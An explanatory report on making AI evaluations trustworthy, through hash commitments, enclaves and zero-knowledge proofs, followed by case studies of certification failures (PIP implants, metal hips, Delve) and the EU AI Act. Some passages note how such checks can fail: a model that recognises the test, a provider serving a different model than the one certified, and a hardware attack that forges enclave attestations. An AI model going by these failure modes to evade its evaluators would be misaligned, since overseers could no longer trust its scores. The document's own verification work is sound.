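Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it may train on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score then means little. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac and colleagues, 2026), the choice is normally between the evaluator handing over the questions and the developer handing over the weights. In practice, the evaluator usually hands over the questions, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's API sends the developer every question. The developer can promise not to keep them, but outsiders cannot check that promise, just as they could not check OpenAI's verbal agreement about FrontierMath.

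Hash commitments, sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can replace some of this trust.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different one.

A developer that publishes the hash of its model's weights commits itself to those weights without showing them. Anyone who later receives the file can hash it and check the result against the published hash. To cheat, the developer would need two models with the same hash. For a good 256-bit hash, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

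Evaluators can commit to their questions in the same way. If a secret is short, the person committing to it adds a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could uncover a committed score between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities.

The developer cannot tune the model to the test questions if the evaluator chooses them only after the developer has committed to the weights. If the evaluator then commits to the questions and the pass mark before seeing any answers, it cannot adjust them to get the result it wants. However, the hashes that record these two commitments do not show that anyone ran the test.

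### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who distrust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for that key.
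2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of software they trust. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and confirm that it gives the same hashes.
4. Each side then sends its files, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score.

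The developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, but hidden code could secretly send the evaluator's questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues solve this by restricting hidden code to a fixed list of operations, such as adding tables of numbers, that cannot send anything out.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the statement is "the model with this hash gets this score on these questions", and the secret is the model's weights. The proof is a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer.

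Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where all three are tables with 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, using only about 50 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ, as long as the random numbers come from a large enough range.

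Proof systems use related random checks, but on numbers that the developer has committed to but not revealed. They also mix in random masks so the developer's responses reveal nothing about the weights. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model.

### One test, from commitment to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model refuses dangerous requests from a secret list of 400. The two sides could use an enclave as follows.

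| Step | What it proves | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a hash of the weights | It cannot swap the model later without detection | That it sells this model |
| The evaluator publishes a hash of the requests, scoring program and pass mark | It cannot change them after seeing the score | That the requests are well chosen and have not leaked |
| Both sides check the enclave's attestation | A genuine chip loaded the software they expected | That the chip is sound and the software has no holes |
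| Both sides upload their files, and the enclave checks them against the published hashes | The committed model will face the committed requests | That nobody with access to the machine can read its memory |
| The enclave runs the test and signs the score together with both hashes | This model got this score on these requests | That the model did not recognise the test, and that the program scored the answers correctly |
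| The enclave posts the signed record to a public log | Nobody can alter the record unnoticed | That everyone sees the same log, and that no bad result is missing from it |

The last risk is smaller than it looks, because Trask and colleagues' system runs code only when both sides approve it. The evaluator therefore knows how many variants of the model have taken the test.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave and remove the need to trust a chip. But the developer has to run the model to produce the proof, and so normally sees the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the evaluator reveals the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. This keeps the developer from tuning the model to the questions, but the evaluator can't safely reuse them for the developer's next model.

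### Enclaves in use

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of most of these steps on Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Amazon's enclaves had no graphics chips, so the model produced about 1.8 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, compared with $0.12 on the graphics chip.

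Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. It answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the less compressed version on the graphics chip. They suggest that a developer could sell the full model and use the compressed one's audit as an approximation. The enclave can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they behave alike, and a gap of 7.5 points is a good reason to test the version being sold.

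Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes much of this problem. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot on an Nvidia H100 chip with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. Two groups tested the model, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither group could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. This was the first such pilot in which both the model and the prompts were confidential. OpenMined had tried a similar set-up in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only with an old public model and five rows of public data.

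Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a clear delay for users with two open models and advises against assuming one fixed overhead. Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not span several graphics chips, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between chips.

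The same method suits tests on medical records. Google Cloud and MLCommons now offer a service that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*. A hospital could use such a service to check a sepsis model on its own patients' records.

Deeper inspection is further off. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would show auditors signals from inside a model without releasing its weights. The paper describes the hardware as ready for production, but the layer that would select and release those signals is still only a design. Tests of AI agents that need the open internet would also be awkward, because any outgoing connection could leak secrets.

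### What the proofs cost

Zero-knowledge proofs were very slow at first but have become much faster. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used a kind of proof that is short and quick to check. Their largest language model had only 250,000 parameters. Each proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, and every token the model generated needed a separate proof.

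*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask about the hidden data, such as whether they include a certain copyrighted work, and get an answer with a proof. In principle, this could show that a developer had not trained on the test questions. Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. But at the highest precision, proving a training step on a single image took more than five minutes, so the method was far too slow for a large language model. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not detect deliberately corrupted data.

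Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training. For a 512-token input, they estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. At that rate, proving 400 such inputs to the largest model would take about 14.6 hours on one graphics chip. They based these estimates on synthetic data, timing the parts of the calculation and adding them up.

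*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. A proof for 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as running the model normally. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size, so timings from different set-ups are hard to compare.

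The newest systems are faster still. *Sable* (2026) takes roughly 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model, or 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's published rate, partly because of better hardware. *Sable* does not hide the weights, so for now it could catch a reseller that swaps open models but could not protect a private one. It reports that another 2026 system, FlashProve, does hide them and takes a similar time per parameter in use. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion parameters, in a single run, by proving only a sample of the model's layers, so it can miss a cheat confined to one layer.

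Enclaves are the more practical choice today for a large test of a leading model. Proofs make more sense for checking a few disputed answers, or where nobody will trust the hardware.

### The public log of website certificates

Web browsers already rely on public logs to check certificates. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser looks for a certificate from an approved issuer stating that the site belongs to the bank. Any approved issuer can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one bad issuer puts the users of almost every site at risk.

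DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, had passed its audits before an intruder used its systems in 2011 to create more than 500 false certificates. One was for Google, and someone used it to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not warn the public. The false Google certificate became public in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

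Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. Issuers submit their certificates to logs that anyone can search. Each log hashes its entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains that depends on every entry. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a certificate is among a billion entries, the log has to supply only about 30 hashes. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates from publicly trusted issuers to be logged.

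In 2015 the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether.

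A log helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025.

Schnabl and colleagues' design posts AI test results to a log like those used for website certificates. Browsers reject certificates that are not logged, which gives issuers a strong reason to use the logs. AI developers face no comparable penalty for advertising an unlogged score.

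### Bad tests, other models and broken chips

South and colleagues write that an attested score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, an enclave could have certified the 0.87 that Epic's first sepsis model scored when researchers counted predictions made after treatment had begun. Secrecy can make a bad test harder to spot. If the enclave releases only an average, nobody can check the answers for scoring mistakes, or notice that a face-recognition system works much better on white men than on other people. The evaluator could let a second expert examine the questions in confidence, or publish them after retiring them.

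The score also applies only to the committed model, and a provider can serve its customers a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too, and having it sign every reply together with the model's hash and audit score. South and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, in which customers challenge the provider to prove that particular replies came from the committed model. If one reply in ten came from a different model, 30 random challenges would include at least one such reply about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But models choose their words partly at random, so the provider also has to record those random choices, or it could blame a mismatch on chance.

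An enclave's security also depends on the chip. The lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer's account of them. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the enclave's protections, but that holds only while the hardware has no exploitable flaw. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap the memory of Intel and AMD servers and extract signing keys, which can be used to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider has.

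In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the security of a machine held by the company they wanted to keep their questions from. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with it, but a test with more at stake would be better run in a data centre that neither side owns. The two sides could also repeat the test on chips from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the score harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a thief needs to break the security of only one of the chips.

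## What a certificate covers and who checks the certifier

Few buyers will check a cryptographic proof or read a full test report. Most look for a certificate, which is only as reliable as the examination behind it, so they need to know what the certifier examined and how likely it was to refuse a bad product.

### Four things a certifier can examine

A certifier may look at a sample of the product, the file that describes its design, the process that makes it, or the system by which the company manages its work. For the blood analyser, these certificates would support quite different conclusions:

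| What the certifier examined | What a buyer may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One analyser | That machine met the standard when tested | Whether the others are like it |
| The design file | A machine built to this design should meet the standard, if the maker's data are true | Whether the factory follows the design |
| The production process | The factory makes each analyser the same way and catches faulty ones | Whether the design is any good |
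| The management system | The company assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects the mistakes it finds | Whether any analyser is accurate |

A factory with excellent production control can still make thousands of identical analysers that are all inaccurate, so buyers of risky products want more than one kind of certificate. But even a design certificate and a quality-system certificate together don't show that anyone opened a finished product to check what was inside.

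### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 90 per cent of a type of product is sound, and a certifier passes 99 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 products, 900 are sound and 891 of those pass. The value of the certificate depends on how many of the 100 unsound ones also pass.

A strict certifier might pass 30 of them. It issues 921 certificates, of which 891 go to sound products, so a pass raises a buyer's confidence from 90 per cent to about 97. A lax certifier that passes 90 of them issues 981 certificates, and a pass raises confidence only to about 91 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of products that are sound, *s* the share of sound products that pass and *u* the share of unsound products that pass, the chance that a certified product is sound is

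*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

Buyers will have trouble telling from the two certifiers' records which is stricter, because one passes 92 per cent of applicants and the other 98. A maker hiding a problem has more reason than a buyer to find out. If enough such makers choose the lax certifier that 30 per cent of its applicants are unsound, only 72 per cent of the products it certifies will be sound, which is worse than the 90 per cent for an average product with no certificate.

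### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in the south of France. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to certify them. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed that approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the design file, which named a medical gel supplied by Nusil.

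By then PIP had been filling implants with a different gel for more than a year. Criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) describes the substitute as industrial-grade silicone.

TÜV told PIP when its auditors were coming, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before they arrived. PIP also removed its purchases of that gel from its computerised records. But it did not falsify the records for Nusil, the approved gel. These showed purchases falling sharply from 2002 and none in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department at their visits between November 2004 and February 2009 but did not conclude that PIP was using another gel.

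French regulators inspected PIP in March 2010, after reports of problems with the implants increased, and found the other gel. TÜV then suspended its certificates. The implants had gone to about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), and a British report in 2012 found that they ruptured twice as often as other makes. The French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

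PIP went into liquidation, so women who wanted compensation turned to the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud and extensive false paperwork, and that the rules required a notified body to verify the maker's procedures, not to test finished products. The French criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim when they convicted PIP's managers, but that doesn't settle whether TÜV was careless, because a careless auditor can also be a victim of fraud.

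TÜV also told the civil courts that comparing gel purchases with implants was difficult. PIP bought many materials for many products, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, allow for cancelled orders and existing stocks, and match the result to one type of implant. TÜV argued that nobody would do this without a reason for suspicion, and that the reported rupture rate had stayed close to the average until late 2009. This is a reasonable objection to routinely reconciling every material, but it is much weaker for 2004, when stocks could explain the figures only if PIP had been storing about three years' worth of its most important ingredient.

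### Ten years of contradictory judgments

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in new cases | Liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to make unannounced visits, but a duty to act on warning signs |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision annulled |
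| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not at fault |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 only |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault upheld in the Aix case, compensation to be reconsidered |

The Toulon court took the broadest view of a certifier's job. It held in 2013 that notified bodies have a public role and guarantee the safety of what they certify, according to *French PIP/TÜV decision* by CMS (the law firm, not the American agency that inspected Theranos). The court faulted TÜV for never making an unannounced visit and for reading the accounts too superficially. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV had paid about €5.8 million to 1,700 women by the time the appeal court cleared it.

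The case before the EU Court of Justice came from Germany. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012, and sought €40,000 from TÜV. The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court added that certification exists to protect patients, and left national law to decide when they can claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June.

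Under this ruling, a certifier had to read the purchasing records only if it had a warning sign, but in PIP's case the clearest warning sign was in those records. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), the Versailles court accepted that TÜV had known of nothing to suggest non-compliance and had responded properly to the information it received. The Aix court held that TÜV should have compared PIP's gel purchases with its implants anyway, because people already suspected such implants of being risky.

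In 2023 the Cour de cassation relied on a narrower ground. The auditors admitted that they had checked the purchasing department, so they had access to evidence of the mismatch, which was obvious enough to justify an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since PIP hid the gel only when it knew that auditors were coming. A phone call to Nusil about the quantities it had delivered would also have shown that PIP was using something else.

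TÜV still won part of the case. The Aix court had held it responsible for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began, although it could not have noticed the mismatch before its November 2004 audit. The Cour de cassation called this contradictory and sent the question of compensation to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV or the women could appeal that court's rulings.

Liability has been a slow and uncertain penalty for a certifier. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, or about €40 million, nearly eleven years after the fraud came to light. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had received the certified model. An auditor deciding in 2004 whether to spend another afternoon on the accounts would have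 given little weight to such a distant risk.

### Fake products as a test of certifiers

One way to find out whether certifiers approve unsound products is to send them one. This is quicker than waiting for a court to examine a single certifier's conduct after a disaster.

In 2012 journalists from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a Chinese manufacturer and an all-metal hip implant. They based the design on a real implant that its maker had recalled, and their file contained evidence that the design would shed metal into patients' bodies. Staff at a Czech notified body indicated they were willing to approve the implant.

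The Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten offered notified bodies the netting from a bag of mandarins as a vaginal mesh, and three of them appeared willing to approve it. Schouten's work helped inspire the Implant Files of 2018, for which some 250 journalists examined the safety of breast, heart and joint implants (Wery, 2018, *Scandale des implants*).

These stings are limited evidence. No notified body issued a final certificate, and one that seemed friendly in a sales meeting might have found the problem later. The journalists also didn't approach a random sample, so their results can't be used to estimate an average pass rate. But the worst certifier matters more than the average one, because a certificate from any notified body allows a product to be sold throughout the EU, and a dishonest maker can shop around as the journalists did.

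A regulator could do the same thing systematically, by planting applications for fake, unsound products. If a strict certifier passes 30 per cent of unsound products and a lax one passes 90 per cent, all three of three planted files would get past the strict one about 3 per cent of the time and the lax one about 73 per cent. A handful of fakes would reveal more about a certifier's strictness than thousands of ordinary applications, though certifiers would have to spend time on products that nobody will sell.

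### What Europe changed, and the delays

The European Commission tightened the rules in September 2013, before the first Toulon judgment. According to CMS, notified bodies were required to make unannounced inspections, check samples and employ properly qualified staff. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required unannounced inspections at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, it also requires notified bodies to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the quantities of finished devices. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so PIP would have faced at least one unannounced inspection under these rules.

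National authorities now assess notified bodies jointly with experts from the Commission and other countries. Many of the old bodies did not seek or obtain designation under the new rules, and those that remained had to recheck devices already on the market. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications under the regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU had delayed the regulation's start from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 it gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to obtain new certificates.

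Delay can harm patients too. Children's heart specialists warned that makers were withdrawing specialised catheters that sold too few units to justify the cost of certification. Delay also keeps devices approved under the old, weaker rules on sale for longer. The Commission proposed looser rules in December 2025, partly in response to these problems. Regulators who want to reduce the burden could start by cutting paperwork and keep surprise visits and the comparison of two totals, which are among the cheaper checks and would have caught PIP.

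### Accreditation and audit oversight

Buyers usually cannot test a certifier by submitting fake products, so they depend on someone else to check it. Accreditation bodies do this by reading the certifier's files, interviewing its staff and accompanying its auditors on some visits. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which makes it harder for certifiers to seek out a lenient one, whereas several compete in the United States. Accreditation bodies also review each other.

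Accreditation covers particular kinds of work. A certifier accredited for food-safety audits may also sell certificates in a field where nobody has assessed it, so buyers should check that the accreditation includes the standard named on the certificate. Assessors mostly judge competence and procedure, and an auditor who knows an assessor is watching will probably be more careful. Britain's accreditation body had accredited the BBA, which certified the Grenfell panels, and the Grenfell inquiry found that the accreditation body's assessments lacked rigour.

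Financial auditing has a stronger overseer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects the largest American audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits and read the working papers, in which auditors record what they checked and found. The PCAOB's (2025) inspection report on an Indian firm has separate parts for audit opinions that the evidence did not support, other breaches of the rules, problems with independence, and quality control. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of quality control secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

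PCAOB inspectors found unsupported opinions in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. An opinion is unsupported if the auditor did not gather enough evidence for it, so it may still be correct. The inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, the auditors were registered firms that knew they might be inspected. Comparable figures for certifiers of devices or AI companies would be very useful to buyers.

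Firms can also find out in advance what an overseer plans to check. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees gave confidential lists of planned audit inspections to KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. KPMG staff then improved the working papers for those audits before the inspectors came. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### What an AI management certificate attests

The best-known certificate for AI companies belongs in the last row of the first table. It certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. To get it, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The company chooses which products and departments to include. It also records which of the standard's listed safeguards it applies and why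 it leaves out the rest.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum rate of dangerous answers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under this standard. A customer can infer from the certificate that an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI risks within the certificate's scope, but not that Claude will refuse to help with a weapon.

Even when the auditor is strict, such a certificate may be only weak evidence about the model, as the earlier calculation shows. Suppose 99 per cent of companies with a safe model pass the management audit, and so do 90 per cent of companies with an unsafe one, because their paperwork and procedures are also in order. A pass then raises confidence that the model is safe from 90 to 91 per cent, the same increase as from the lax certifier's pass. The certificate could still be strong evidence about what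 the auditor examined, such as whether the company investigates complaints.

Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, including on what auditors must know about AI and how long audits should take. That should make it harder to sell short audits by people with no AI experience. But it came 19 months after the standard that companies were certifying against, so the earliest certificates predate it, and even a well-qualified auditor who follows it assesses only the management system.

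### The dispute over Delve

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on their security controls. The PCAOB does not oversee these reports, because its job is to oversee audits of public companies and brokers. State licensing boards and the accounting profession's own peer reviews are the main checks on the firms that sign them.

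Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for such audits, and had more than 1,700 customers by its own count. In March 2026 an anonymous writer whose employer was a customer accused it of arranging reports without real verification. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), relied on a leaked spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft reports. It says the drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions when customers received them to fill in, and that in the examples it compared, the final report differed from the draft only by a digital signature. It also says that a grammar correction made to one sentence in August 2025 appeared in every later report, and alleges that two audit firms handled more than 99 per cent of Delve's customers over six months. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a further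 allegation, that some conclusions existed before the audited period had ended.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. It says Delve does not issue compliance reports, that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It adds that companies using the same set of controls will naturally have similar reports, and that its ready-made documents are templates for customers to edit, not evidence.

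In a second statement, Delve's chief executive said that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced free repeat audits, the removal of some audit firms from its network and a halt to any automation involved in audit work. Kaushik also called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and on data that an attacker had stolen after buying the product under false pretences. The start-up programme Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), but neither this nor the apology proves fraud.

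Shared templates could explain why the descriptions of controls match. They explain identical test results less well, if the drafts contained any, because results should depend on what an auditor found at each company. Delve says customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls, so the dispute is mainly over what the drafts contained and whether anyone did the testing afterwards. The auditors' working papers, if they exist, could settle that. The PCAOB would demand the same kind of papers when inspecting a public company's audit.

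The allegations concern security and privacy reports, not AI certificates, although Delve's AWS marketplace listing includes ISO 42001 among the frameworks it supports. A false report would not prove that a customer's security was bad. Scape, a Delve customer, told its own clients in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve, and that the open question was whether anyone had properly verified them. The compliance report was meant to give those clients more than Scape's word that the controls worked.

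## Legal duties to be checked and to act on findings

An auditor can find a serious fault, report it accurately, and see the maker go on selling the product. What happens next depends largely on the law, which can place four separate duties on a maker:

- **To disclose.** The maker publishes what it tested and found, or reports it to an authority.
- **To be checked.** The maker lets someone else examine the product or its records.
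- **To respond.** When a check finds a fault, the maker corrects it by a deadline or gives its reasons for not doing so.
- **To keep checking after sale.** The maker or an authority goes on measuring how the product performs in use.

A law can require a company to disclose, to be checked or to respond to findings without requiring the other two. A company that only has to disclose and be checked could publish an auditor's finding that its blood analyser is inaccurate without changing anything.

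Theranos's laboratory had to respond to the problems CMS found. In March 2016, CMS rejected the company's plan to correct them. That July, CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Elizabeth Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

### Metal hips and joint registries

In an artificial hip, a ball at the top of the thigh bone turns in a cup in the pelvis. Most cups used to have a plastic lining, which slowly wears away. In the 1990s and 2000s several companies promoted hips with two metal surfaces, which they expected to last longer in young, active patients. But metal also wears, and in some patients the particles it shed destroyed the surrounding muscle and bone.

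DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling a metal hip called the ASR outside the United States in 2003. One version capped the top of the patient's thigh bone, and another, the ASR XL, replaced it. The FDA cleared the XL in 2005 as substantially equivalent to hips already on sale, without requiring a clinical trial.

Joint registries revealed the problem. Hospitals report every hip replacement to these databases, which record the patient, the date and the exact implant. If a surgeon later has to replace the implant, the registry links that operation to the first one, so it can calculate what share of each model fails within a given time.

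An individual surgeon sees too few patients to tell that a hip implant model is bad. Suppose 3 per cent of ordinary implants need replacing within five years, compared with 12 per cent of a bad model. A surgeon who has implanted 20 of the bad model can expect two or three failures, but 20 ordinary implants would still have about a 12 per cent chance of producing two or more. A registry with 1,000 of the bad model would record about 120 failures, while the same number of ordinary implants would produce about 30, give or take about 5, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

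Australia's registry found in 2007 that the ASR was failing unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia in December 2009 but kept selling it elsewhere. The New York Times later reported that the FDA had refused to approve the capping version in August 2009, after reviewing the company's own safety studies, and that DePuy kept marketing it abroad. DePuy recalled both versions worldwide in August 2010, when the registry for England and Wales showed that 12 per cent of the capping hips and 13 per cent of the XLs had needed replacing within five years. About 93,000 people had received one.

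DePuy had blamed its hip's failures on surgeons positioning the cup badly. Surgical technique alone is unlikely to explain them, because the Birmingham hip, a competing metal cap, failed much less often in the same registries. But position does affect how a metal hip wears, and registry data can't fully separate a bad implant from bad surgery.

The registries checked hips very well after they went on sale. But in 2007 no rule required that a finding like Australia's lead to action within a set time in every country where the hip was on sale. The Australian registry could publish its figures but had no power to stop sales, and three years passed before the global recall.

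The registries also showed that the problem went beyond one company. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012) analysed more than 400,000 operations in England and Wales. Among younger women, 6.1 per cent of metal-on-metal hips with a 46 mm ball needed replacing within five years, compared with 1.6 per cent of hips with a 28 mm metal ball and a plastic cup. In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

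A registry can detect a faulty implant only after thousands of patients have received it. It limits the harm from faults that earlier checks missed, but it cannot replace those checks.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains all four duties on paper. Its strictest rules for AI products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. The company that puts such a system on the market, called the provider, must test it, document it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable or withdraw it. National authorities can demand the documentation and data, and order a correction or a recall.

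For most of these uses, however, providers carry out the pre-sale assessment themselves, as toy makers do for the CE mark. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition systems, must be assessed by a notified body if the provider has not followed the official technical standards. When AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body's assessment, as many medical devices do, that assessment covers the AI too.

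None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. After those dates, a provider that breaches the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

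The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice spells out how, and developers that sign it agree to have such models tested both internally and by independent external evaluators. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

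The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo Research, which does such evaluations and would benefit from better access, warns that without it evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine both the EU's rules and the American state laws.

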